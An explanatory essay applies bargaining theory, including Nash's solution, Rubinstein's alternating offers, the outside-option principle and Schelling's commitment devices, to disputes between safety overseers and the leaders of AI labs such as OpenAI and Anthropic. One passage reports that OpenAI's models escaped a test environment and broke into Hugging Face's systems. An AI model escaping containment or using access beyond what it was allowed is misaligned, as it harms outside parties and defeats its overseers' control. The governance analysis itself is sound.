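# How outside options shape bargaining between safety overseers and the leaders of AI labs

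## Who oversees AI labs and what they bargain over

A safety overseer is a person or body with some formal power over an AI company and a duty to put safety, or the company's public mission, first. Nonprofit directors, trustees and board committees hold such powers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. These powers may not be enough for overseers to achieve what they want. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, Altman had his job back and only one of the existing directors still had a seat (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

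Economists who study bargaining explain outcomes like this by what each side would have had without a deal. Their method also suits the less public dealings between overseers and lab leadership, meaning the chief executive, founders and senior managers who run a lab from day to day.

### Where the overseers get their powers

Investors oversee an ordinary startup. Venture capital firms buy preferred shares, take board seats and, through the board, hire and fire senior managers, as Fan and Nguyen describe. Founders who wanted someone other than investors to make the final decisions on safety have had to use other legal forms, usually several at once.

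OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation with no shareholders, and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit parent (since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation) appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation has this control through special voting rights. It owned only 26% of the company when the new structure took effect, slightly less than Microsoft. The two boards overlap almost completely, so most of the people who oversee the company are also its directors.

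OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. But directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty as long as some person of sound judgment would approve the decision.

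Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in July 2026. It dismissed shareholders' claims over a financing that would raise two investors' combined stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed and disinterested board should have "significant protection and flexibility". Such a board can therefore delay a profitable release on safety grounds, or go ahead with it, with little fear of a lawsuit. This corporate form allows directors to consider safety but gives an outside overseer almost no leverage over their decision.

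Anthropic's overseers get their power mainly from a special class of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds this stock. Class T is a single share, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), and the trustees in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Another single share, Class F, is to give Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

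A board committee is the simplest arrangement. The Delaware Code lets a board set up committees of one or more of its own directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. It has a reserved power, which is a decision that a charter or contract keeps for the overseer. The committee can halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general secured that term in 2025, along with a rule that OpenAI Group's directors may not consider the shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. That rule is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. Fan and Nguyen would go further and have the law require a board-level safety committee at every AI startup.

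### What each party can withhold

A reserved power gives overseers something to bargain with, but leaders, staff and investors also have things they can withhold. Leaders can withhold their continued service and, less visibly, their knowledge of what the models can do. Staff can withhold their labour, and a frontier lab is worth little without its researchers. Investors can withhold money. OpenAI's backers had no vote in 2023, as Confino pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023), but they might have been able to pull future funding, depending on the terms of their deals. Microsoft could have gone further and withheld the computers that ran OpenAI's models.

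Computing power has since become a source of leverage. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, so its supplier is also a competitor. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the bill at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, and reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could cancel in a shortage and sign again at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic almost no choice. Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, since its income would fall if computing power became cheap. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the exchange in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

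Musk had earlier claimed a different sort of exit, writing that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) described this as a kill-switch clause. The condition was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract. If the contract does include it, a rival has something close to a safety veto over Anthropic.

Governments can withhold permission from a lab that wants to restructure. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the proposal for more than a year before issuing a statement of no objection (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By then, the plan again gave the nonprofit control. California also had a say because state law makes its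 attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, according to the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI. A public authority that can step in when a lab's internal oversight fails is called a regulatory backstop. Overseers who can credibly call on one have leverage beyond their own votes.

### What they bargain over

Release dates are the most visible thing they bargain over. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be held back. He also said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had delayed a release without such a request. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, reported the testimony and found it encouraging, but noted that the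 public does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

Safety tests are tied to release dates because they take up the time before a launch. The parties can disagree about who runs them, how long they last and which results should stop work. The wording of the rules on testing also matters a good deal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its older safety rules, provides for outside parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. In the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, the company "may solicit and obtain input". Not For Private Gain regards the change as a retreat.

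Overseers and lab leaders also bargain over resources. Safety researchers need staff time and chips that product teams also want, and overseers need their own staff. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the Delaware terms entitle OpenAI's nonprofit to use the company's technology and have access to its employees. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired for grant-making. The safety committee's members are part-time directors who can stop a launch but may have no staff to read the test results for them.

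Board seats are worth bargaining over because the people who hold them will handle every later dispute. OpenAI agreed that within a year of its restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months after the restructuring, it had not named one. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a founder of the Alignment Research Center who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

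Access to information may matter most, since overseers cannot object to what they have not heard about. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

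A salary negotiation with invented figures illustrates the terms economists use. An engineer's work would be worth $100,000 a year to a firm. During the negotiation, she earns money at a rate of $60,000 a year from freelance jobs, which she would give up if she joined. Agreement would therefore create a gain of $40,000 a year. This gain is called the surplus, and the two sides are negotiating over how to divide it. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets without an agreement, which is $60,000 a year for the engineer and nothing for the firm, since the job stays unfilled. If the two sides are equally patient, they will probably split the surplus evenly, giving her a salary of $80,000.

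Her freelance income is an inside option, something a party receives during the dispute while a deal is still possible. The higher it is, the longer she can hold out. An outside option is what she would get by ending the talks for good and going elsewhere. If a rival firm makes her a fixed offer of $75,000, she can threaten to take it, but the first firm can ignore her because it knows she would rather have $80,000. If the rival offers $90,000, her threat is credible because she would prefer to carry it out, and the firm must match the offer to keep her. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives an example of a threat that isn't credible, in which an employee earning £65,001 uses an offer of £65,000 to demand a raise.

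Muthoo wrote about house sales, wages and marriages, and applying the same terms to AI labs extends that work. An overseer's outside option might be to dismiss the chief executive and accept whatever remains of the company, or to refer the dispute to a regulator. A chief executive's might be to join a rival and take much of the staff along. Inside options matter while a release is under review. A lab that earns well from its existing models can wait for the committee, but each week of delay hurts leadership more when a competitor is about to launch.

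Unlike the engineer, who bargains for her own pay, an overseer bargains on behalf of a mission and judges the outcome by how well that mission fares. Wrecking the company might hurt leadership badly but still be a poor threat if the overseer believes that the mission would fail with the company or that less careful people would continue the work.

### Why most of it happens out of sight

Two parties who know each other's options have little reason to fight. Each can see roughly where bargaining would end, and delay hurts them both, so they settle there at once. Muthoo attributes harmful delays, such as strikes and wars, mainly to one side knowing something the other doesn't, or to the parties having publicly committed to demands they can't easily abandon.

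In a lab, this would mean that much of an overseer's influence leaves no trace. A chief executive who expects the committee to reject a launch without a certain test will run the test beforehand, so nobody votes and outsiders see no conflict. Anticipation works against overseers too. Directors who expect the staff to revolt will not propose a dismissal, however strong they think the case is, and outsiders again see no conflict.

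Kolter testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority, but this is hard to interpret. Leadership may have known that the committee would win and seen no point in arguing, or the committee may have asked only for delays that leadership could easily tolerate. Counting vetoes would not show which explanation is right. It would help to know what the company had planned before it considered the committee's reaction, but outsiders rarely learn that.

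Muthoo's point about information also suggests that open conflict is most likely where one side knows much more than the other. A lab's leaders know far more about its models than part-time directors do. An overseer who suspects that the leaders are withholding information may doubt a truthful assurance and delay a release that both sides would have approved if they had seen the same evidence.

### Decoration, or power that answers to nobody

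Critics of these arrangements worry that the overseers are there for show. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's two formal delays are now weak evidence that it has. Transformer reported that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the overseers are this weak, oversight could do harm, since regulators and staff may become less vigilant in the belief that somebody else can stop the lab.

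An overseer that answers to no one is an equally serious worry. Confino wrote that the 2023 OpenAI board "answers to no one". Its members accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving details, and investors who had put in billions could not vote them out. Even a well-meaning overseer can misjudge a risk or be careless with a company on which thousands of people depend, so there needs to be a way to appeal its decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops notes that Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors under an agreement the company has not published, and presumes that this agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. That would be a check on the trustees, but it would make them answerable to the people whose profits they may need to delay. Supervision by a public official avoids that conflict. However, California's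 attorney general supervises charitable assets, which covers OpenAI through its nonprofit parent, and Anthropic has no such parent.

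## When an outside option changes the terms of a deal

The engineer in the salary example gained from her freelance income but got nothing from a rival firm's offer of $75,000. Economists derive both results from explicit bargaining models, which also show when the results fail. These results matter for AI labs because an overseer may hold a power that looks strong in a charter but doesn't affect its deals with the leadership.

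### Splitting the difference

The oldest of these models, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), leaves out the haggling. Nash asked what two rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect from a deal, given the deals open to them and what each would have without one. He required that no other available deal be better for both, that parties in interchangeable positions gain equally, and that their choice stay the same if deals they would not have chosen are removed. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, with each gain measured from what that party would have without agreement.

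If the parties can pay each other, and each values money in proportion to the amount, the product is largest when their gains are equal. Each side then gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which economists call splitting the difference. If Anna and Ben can share £100 by agreeing and get nothing otherwise, each should expect £50. If Ben would have £30 without a deal, the surplus falls to £70 and he gets £30 plus £35, or £65. If he would have £60 without a deal, he gets £80.

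The phrase "without a deal" is ambiguous. Ben might be without a deal because he and Anna are still arguing, because he has left, or because something has cut the talks short. Nash's formula needs a single number for Ben's disagreement payoff but doesn't specify which of these situations it should come from. Economists had to model the haggling itself to work that out.

### Alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982) modelled bargaining as a simple game in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Anna proposes how to split £100 with Ben. Ben either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later. They can alternate like this for ever. Delay is costly because a pound received in the next round is worth only δ pounds now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient people.

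Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon at any point in the talks, including points they never reach. This requirement rules out bluffs, which could otherwise make almost any split an equilibrium. For example, if Anna vowed to accept nothing below £90 and Ben believed her, he would do best to take £10. Under the requirement, Ben can ignore the vow unless Anna would still prefer to keep it after he had refused.

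To find the solution, write x for the fraction of the money that a proposer keeps. The game looks the same to whoever is proposing, so Ben would also keep x if he refused Anna's offer and made his own in the next round. That prospect is worth δx to him now. Anna must therefore offer him δx, and she has no reason to offer more. She keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives

x = 1/(1 + δ).

Ben gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, Anna keeps £52.63 and Ben gets £47.37. With δ at 0.99, Anna keeps only £50.25. As both become very patient, the advantage of going first disappears and they split the money evenly, as in Nash's solution. They agree in the first round.

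This calculation assumed that every proposer gets the same share. A proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton removes that assumption. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the field, sets out the proof. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder who refuses will get at least m in the next round, so no proposer can keep more than 1 − δm. A responder will also accept anything above δM, so no proposer has to settle for less than 1 − δM. The gap between M and m can therefore be no larger than δ times itself. Since δ is below 1, the gap must be zero, and there is only one equilibrium.

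In this model, the more patient party gets the larger share. If the rounds are very short, the parties' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. For example, if Anna loses 2% of the value with each week of delay and Ben loses 1%, Ben gets two-thirds of the money. Rubinstein also considered people who lose a fixed sum with each round of delay. In that case, if the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other person, she gets everything. This is hard to believe as a forecast, but it shows how much can depend on who loses more by waiting.

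### Adding a way out

Ben now has an outside option, but Anna does not. After refusing an offer, he can leave for good and collect a fixed fraction w of £100 from somebody else, and Anna then gets nothing.

Anna must offer Ben at least as much as he would get by refusing. If he refuses, he can either keep bargaining or leave. If w is below δ/(1 + δ), he would rather keep bargaining, so Anna can disregard the option and the shares stay the same. If w is higher, she must offer him w and keeps 1 − w.

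Ben cannot do better by rejecting that and making a counter-offer. Anna would accept δ(1 − w) in the next round, because if she refused, she would get 1 − w a round later. Ben would keep 1 − δ(1 − w) in the next round, which is worth δ[1 − δ(1 − w)] to him now. This is less than w whenever w is above δ/(1 + δ). Ben therefore receives whichever is larger, δ/(1 + δ) or w. The survey credits this result to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, and economists call it the outside-option principle.

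If both parties are very patient, an outside option worth £30 leaves Ben's share at £50, whereas splitting the difference would give him £65. An option worth £60 raises his share to £60, not the £80 he would get by splitting the difference. Anna has to match the £60 to keep him, but he has no threat that would make her offer more. If both had outside options, and these were worth more than £100 in total, they would not make a deal.

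### Income during the dispute

The result changes if Ben gets his £30 by staying in the talks. Suppose he receives an instalment in every round without agreement, and the instalments would be worth £30 in total if the talks never ended. Each instalment is then £30 × (1 − δ). If Ben refuses an offer, he collects one instalment and then makes the next offer himself.

Let A be the number of pounds that Anna keeps when she proposes and B the number that Ben keeps when he does. Anna must leave Ben his instalment plus the present value of B, so A = 100 − 30(1 − δ) − δB. Ben must leave Anna the present value of A, so B = 100 − δA. Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 70/(1 + δ). If both are very patient, Anna gets about £35 and Ben about £65, as if they had split the difference with £30 as Ben's disagreement payoff.

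Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, worked out when Nash's formula is a good shortcut for analysing a bargaining game. They compared two reasons to settle: impatience and fear that the talks will collapse. Both lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle is slight, but they call for different disagreement payoffs. The right payoff is each side's income during the dispute if they are impatient, and what each would have after the talks collapsed if they fear a collapse.

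So £30 that Ben would receive after an accidental collapse can raise his share to £65, while £30 he could get by choosing to walk out does not raise it. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, makes the same distinction between a random breakdown and a strategic decision to leave. Real talks may involve both impatience and a risk of collapse. If the chance of a collapse in each short period equals the rate at which the parties discount the future, the £30 enters the survey's formula at half its value, and Ben gets £57.50.

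The table gives Ben's share of the £100 for payoffs of different sizes, assuming that both parties are very patient.

| Value of Ben's alternative | His share if he receives it during the dispute | His share if he must leave to get it |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £50 | £50 |
| £30 | £65 | £50 |
| £50 | £75 | £50 |
| £60 | £80 | £60 |
| £90 | £95 | £90 |

Each extra pound of income during the dispute adds 50p to Ben's share. An extra pound on his outside option adds nothing until the option reaches £50, and a full pound after that. Making it slightly less painful for a weak bargainer to leave may therefore do nothing to strengthen their position.

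### Holding a release and dismissing a chief executive

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, complained that legal scholars often split the difference where they should have applied the outside-option principle. Wickelgren's test is whether the threatened action is reversible. An injunction against a harmful activity is an inside option because its holder is free of the activity while negotiating a price for lifting the injunction.

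In an Oklahoma mining case, by contrast, a company had promised to restore the topsoil on a farmer's land. In Wickelgren's stylised version, the work would cost the company $30,000 and be worth $8,000 to the farmer, so both would gain if the company paid to be excused. Splitting the difference gives a payment of $19,000. But once the soil is restored, there is nothing left to negotiate, so the farmer's right to insist on restoration is an outside option. Wickelgren concludes that the company need pay only $8,000. The company feels no pressure to offer more, because it spends nothing on a settlement or the restoration while the talks continue.

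None of these economists was writing about AI labs. Applying the distinction to safety overseers is an interpretation, and the payoffs in the following example are illustrative.

An overseer's power to hold back a release while talks continue resembles the injunction. The hold protects the public in the meantime, and the overseer can lift it once the terms are good enough. OpenAI's safety committee has a power of this kind. Suppose agreeing on a release plan is worth 100 in total, and an endless hold would be worth 30 to the overseer and nothing to the leadership. The overseer should then get 65, perhaps as longer tests or a smaller initial release.

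Dismissing the chief executive is an outside option, because it ends the negotiation with that person. So is resigning from the board. If dismissal is worth 30 to the overseer, threatening it adds nothing to the 50 the overseer could have got by bargaining. If it is worth 60, the overseer gets 60. An overseer could therefore gain more from a modest power to delay than from a drastic power to dismiss. The chief executive will know that a director who wants two more weeks of testing will rarely think the matter worth a change of chief executive.

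Income from the lab's existing products can cancel this advantage. If that income is worth 30 to the leadership while the new model waits, the surplus from agreement falls to 40. Each side gets the 30 it has without agreement plus 20, half the surplus, so the overseer's share returns to 50.

The effects of a hold can also become irreversible. Wickelgren notes that an injunction works differently if it permanently drives the other side's customers to competitors, and a long hold could do this to a lab whose rivals are about to launch. Dismissal can sometimes be reversed. Altman returned five days after he was dismissed in 2023, so his dismissal became one stage of a continuous negotiation.

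The value of a hold may also not be a fixed number, because it can depend on what both sides do during the dispute. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties' payoffs during a dispute depend on both parties' actions, and found that the game can have many equilibria. In a lab, leaders might respond to a hold by moving chips away from safety research, and the overseer might widen its demands. The terms would then depend on what each side expects the other to do while they disagree, and the simple formula would no longer predict a single deal.

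### What experiments found

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle against the idea that bargainers split the difference. According to Wickelgren, the subjects were London School of Economics students who had never studied bargaining theory. Any outside option should raise its holder's share if people split the difference, but under the principle it should matter only when its holder would otherwise leave to take it. The principle predicted the students' agreements much better.

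This supports the principle as a forecast but doesn't explain why people behave that way. When an outside option is small, the principle predicts a roughly even split, which many people also think is fair. Wickelgren points out that the principle generally gives a more equal division than splitting the difference does. With an option worth £60, for instance, the principle gives shares of £60 and £40 instead of £80 and £20. Students who preferred equal splits might therefore have reached much the same deals as students who had reasoned through the game.

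Later experiments suggest that the preference for equality is real. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs rather than receive assigned ones. In about a quarter of cases, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still made less use of their bargaining position than theory predicts. If directors behave similarly, an overseer with a strong bargaining position may settle for a compromise that looks balanced when it could have got more.

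Chang and Kim compared buyers with and without an outside option and found no significant difference in what either buyers or sellers earned. Some buyers turned down an offer, hoping the next would be better. Chang and Kim also proved that the difference theory predicts between the two situations disappears if even a tiny fraction of buyers are optimistic in this way. Theories of outside options assume that people correctly predict what will follow a refusal, so a little misplaced optimism may be enough to make the theories' predictions wrong.

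### Who may leave, and when

In the model behind the outside-option principle, Ben can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer from Anna, so she always has a last chance to keep him. Binmore and colleagues regard this as a fair description of face-to-face bargaining. But their survey also describes work by Shaked from 1987 on markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone. There, a caller can make an offer and hang up for good if the other person refuses, which lets the caller present the offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other person believes this and others in which they don't.

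Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics went further and let both parties leave after any refusal. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, explains why this overturns the principle. Whoever makes an offer can threaten to leave if the other side refuses, and so may be able to take almost everything. But the proposer becomes the responder in the next round and may then get almost nothing, so leaving at once can look attractive by comparison even if it is worth nothing. Outside options of any size can therefore affect the deal, and many deals become possible.

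An experiment in *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested whether it matters that the proposer can leave. Theory predicts that the first proposer gets significantly more when both proposers and responders can leave than when only responders can. The results agreed with the theory once Sloof allowed for a sizeable group of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes.

A lab's rules on meetings and notice could matter for the same reason. If the board must hear the chief executive before voting on a dismissal, the leadership has a last chance to make an offer, as in the face-to-face model. A board that can vote on the day its demand is refused is more like the caller who can hang up. It may get much more than the principle predicts, or the leadership may think its ultimatum is a bluff.

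Outside options can also change during the talks. Cunyat describes a model by Rubio in which the value of leaving varies from one period to the next, and an option that is valuable in only one period can still affect the deal. An overseer whose threat is strong only in the month before a funding round could therefore use it to improve terms agreed earlier. Cunyat also reviews a model by Compte and Jehiel in which each offer raises the value of the other side's outside option. Bargainers may then open with offers that aren't serious, because a generous one would encourage the other side to leave.

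The principle also holds only if each side knows roughly what the other wants. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* describes a seller who is worse off for having an outside option. A buyer who places a low value on the goods would normally prove it by holding out. If the seller might end the talks and sell elsewhere, holding out is harder, so the seller has more trouble telling such buyers from those who could pay more. Similarly, a lab's chief executive might say that the company cannot afford another month of tests, and an overseer that is quick to end talks may never find out whether this is true.

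An existing contract can matter too. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* studies a worker who already has a job and uses a better outside offer to ask for a raise. When both sides are patient enough, any wage from the value of the outside offer up to the entire surplus can be an equilibrium. The worker may also leave, which never happens in the basic model.

### When the outside option is another negotiation

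Ben's £60 was a fixed offer, but outside options are often less certain because their value depends on a further round of bargaining. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to the other. In each round, the seller chooses a buyer to bargain with, and then either the seller or that buyer, chosen at random, proposes a price.

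If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, the principle holds. When the parties are very patient, the seller almost always sells to the buyer who values the item at 100, for a price close to 60. But if behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, any price from 50 to 100 is possible.

Prices below 60 arise when everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round. That buyer loses little by refusing, so the two buyers barely compete. High prices arise when the buyer with the higher value expects that, after a refusal, the seller will spend a long time in fruitless talks with the other buyer before coming back. Prices up to 100 remain possible even if the second buyer values the item at only 30, in which case the principle predicts a price of 50.

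The range of possible prices is narrower if chance also decides which buyer the seller meets in each round. The price is then always 50 when the second buyer's value is 30. When that value is 60, the price is at least 55 but can still be as high as 100.

Abreu and Manea show that the principle holds again for a seller choosing between two buyers if two restrictions are added. A failed negotiation with one buyer must not make a sale to that buyer enormously more likely relative to a sale to the other, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping that the talks will fail. Abreu and Manea find both restrictions plausible but leave researchers to judge whether they suit a given case.

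Many outside options at an AI lab have this form. A board that threatens to replace the chief executive must negotiate with a successor, and a chief executive who threatens to leave must negotiate with a rival lab or investors. The strength of the threat depends partly on what people expect to happen if those talks fail. If everyone assumes the board will return to the current chief executive after one unsuccessful interview, having another candidate may not help the board much.

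### A yes-or-no decision about safety

Anna and Ben could divide their £100 in any way they liked, but a lab either releases a model on a given day or doesn't. Nash dealt with such cases by letting the parties draw lots, so that an even chance of each outcome could serve as the compromise. A safety committee would probably struggle to justify deciding by chance whether to release a dangerous model.

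Even a slight limit on how finely the parties can divide the stake makes the outcome harder to predict. In an example from the survey by Binmore and colleagues, two people can divide a dollar only into whole cents. If both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because waiting another round costs each of them less than a cent and neither has to give up a cent to avoid it. In a yes-or-no dispute, the smallest possible concession is the whole issue, so the theory may not predict the result when the parties are patient.

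An outside option can then be decisive at a much lower value. In another illustrative example, an overseer values a release after further tests at 80 and an immediate release at 20, while the leadership values them at 40 and 90. Without an outside option, either side might get the release it prefers. Now suppose that the overseer can refuse a proposal and dismiss the chief executive, which is worth 30 to the overseer and nothing to the leadership. The overseer will never accept an immediate release, because dismissal is worth more to it. If the leadership knows this, it will agree to the tests, since 40 is better than nothing. If dismissal were worth only 10, the overseer would prefer an immediate release, and its threat would not be credible. The outside option is decisive here if the overseer prefers it to the worst outcome it might otherwise accept, which can be a much easier condition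 to meet than beating an even split.

Labs can usually make a decision less all-or-nothing by letting the parties bargain over terms such as the length of a delay, the number of customers who get early access, or the monitoring that follows a launch. The more terms the parties can adjust, the more their bargaining resembles dividing a sum of money, and the more useful the original principle becomes.

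An overseer's gains are also hard to measure in the same units as the leadership's. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but this doesn't mean that Bill did better, because the scales have no common unit. Similarly, there is no agreed exchange rate between a lower risk of catastrophe and earlier revenue, and a trustee is not supposed to accept money for tolerating more risk. The figure of 65 for an overseer with a hold therefore illustrates only the direction of the effect. The outside-option principle is less affected, because whether a threat to dismiss matters depends only on whether the overseer would prefer dismissal to the deal it otherwise expects.

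Some overseers may have preferences that Nash's theory excludes. Nash assumed that for any good, middling and bad outcome, there is some gamble between the good and the bad that a person likes exactly as much as the middling one. An overseer who wouldn't accept even a tiny chance of catastrophe in return for a better product violates this assumption. No compensation would persuade such an overseer, so the leadership would have to find a plan within the overseer's limits or do without its consent.

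Finally, Nash considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. Anna could not reduce the £60 waiting for Ben. The value of dismissing a chief executive, by contrast, depends on what the chief executive and the staff do next, and might fall from 60 to 10 if they carried on the work elsewhere with less care. In Nash's later model, the bargainers first choose what they will do to each other if the talks fail, and these choices set the disagreement payoffs. According to the survey, that model applies only if the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats.

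## What makes a threat believable

Bargainers who cannot bind themselves to a threat decide whether to carry it out only after the other side has ignored it. By then the threat has failed, and carrying it out may only do damage. Such a threat is therefore credible only if carrying it out would then be at least as good for the bargainer as backing down.

Some threats are easy to believe. An overseer who would rather hold back a model than see it released untested only has to say so. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes such a threat as no more than a statement of one's own incentives. Threats that would hurt both sides are harder to make believable, because the party making them has no wish to carry them out at any point.

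Suppose a board threatens to dismiss the chief executive unless the lab delays a release for more tests, and the chief executive refuses. Suppose also that dismissal would now serve the board's mission less well than backing down, with a value of 20 rather than 35 on an illustrative scale. A chief executive who knows this can ignore the threat.

But the board may have more disputes ahead, and carrying out this threat could make its later ones more believable. If that is worth at least 15, the board should go through with the dismissal. If a reputation for firmness is worth 5 in each later dispute, the board needs to expect at least three of them. With a 75% chance of surviving from each dispute to the next, it can expect exactly three (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ and so on). With a 50% chance, it can expect only one, so dismissal is worth 25 in total and the board should back down. Concern for its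 reputation cannot make a board's threats credible if it expects to lose its seats soon, because it then expects few later disputes.

Directors can also become bolder when they expect to lose their seats. Part of the 35 they get from backing down may come from staying on the board and influencing later releases. If they will lose their seats whatever they do, backing down might be worth only 15, and they would prefer dismissal even without any gain in reputation.

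### Schelling's devices and their equivalents in a lab

Schelling's remedy is to change one's own incentives in advance, in view of the other side. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he or she pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

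Schelling wrote about wage talks, tariffs and military deterrence. Applying the essay's tactics to AI labs is an extension of that work.

An overseer could bind itself with a default that blocks every release unless the overseer signs. Under an ordinary veto, a release goes ahead unless the overseer takes the hostile step of stopping it. To give in under the default, the overseer has to sign a claim that the model is ready. If refusing is worth 20 and giving in is worth 35, a signature that lowers the directors' payoff by 15, through legal exposure or embarrassment, is enough to make refusal credible.

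Such a rule is only as strong as the obstacles to changing it. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. Similarly, a default does little to bind a board that can repeal it by a simple majority.

An overseer can also make a threat believable by handing the decision to an agent with different incentives. A driver may not bother to sue over a minor accident, but an insurance company has more reason to, because it has to protect its reputation in later claims. Similarly, an overseer could bar any model that an outside testing firm fails. The firm would lose nothing from a delayed launch, and its business would depend on people trusting its results. This works less well if labs choose and pay their own testers, since a firm that fails too many models may lose its clients.

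An overseer can also stake its reputation on carrying out a threat. It might publish which test results would make it stop a release, and later publish what it decided. Schelling notes that outsiders must be able to see both the original position and the outcome. OpenAI's safety committee works largely out of public view, so it cannot easily stake its reputation with the public. It can still do so with the company's leaders, who see its decisions and will have to deal with it again.

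Finally, an overseer can make a large threat more believable by dividing it into small steps. In Schelling's example, ending all foreign aid would be so painful for both governments that the recipient may not believe the threat, but a small cut for each misuse of funds is plausible, and the first few cuts make the rest more believable. An overseer could add a week to its review for each missing test report, or reduce the number of customers in the first release, without much harm to itself.

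Leaders can also act in small steps, for example by giving a new model to their own staff, then to a few customers, then to everyone. An overseer whose only power is to dismiss a leader may never find a single step serious enough to justify dismissal.

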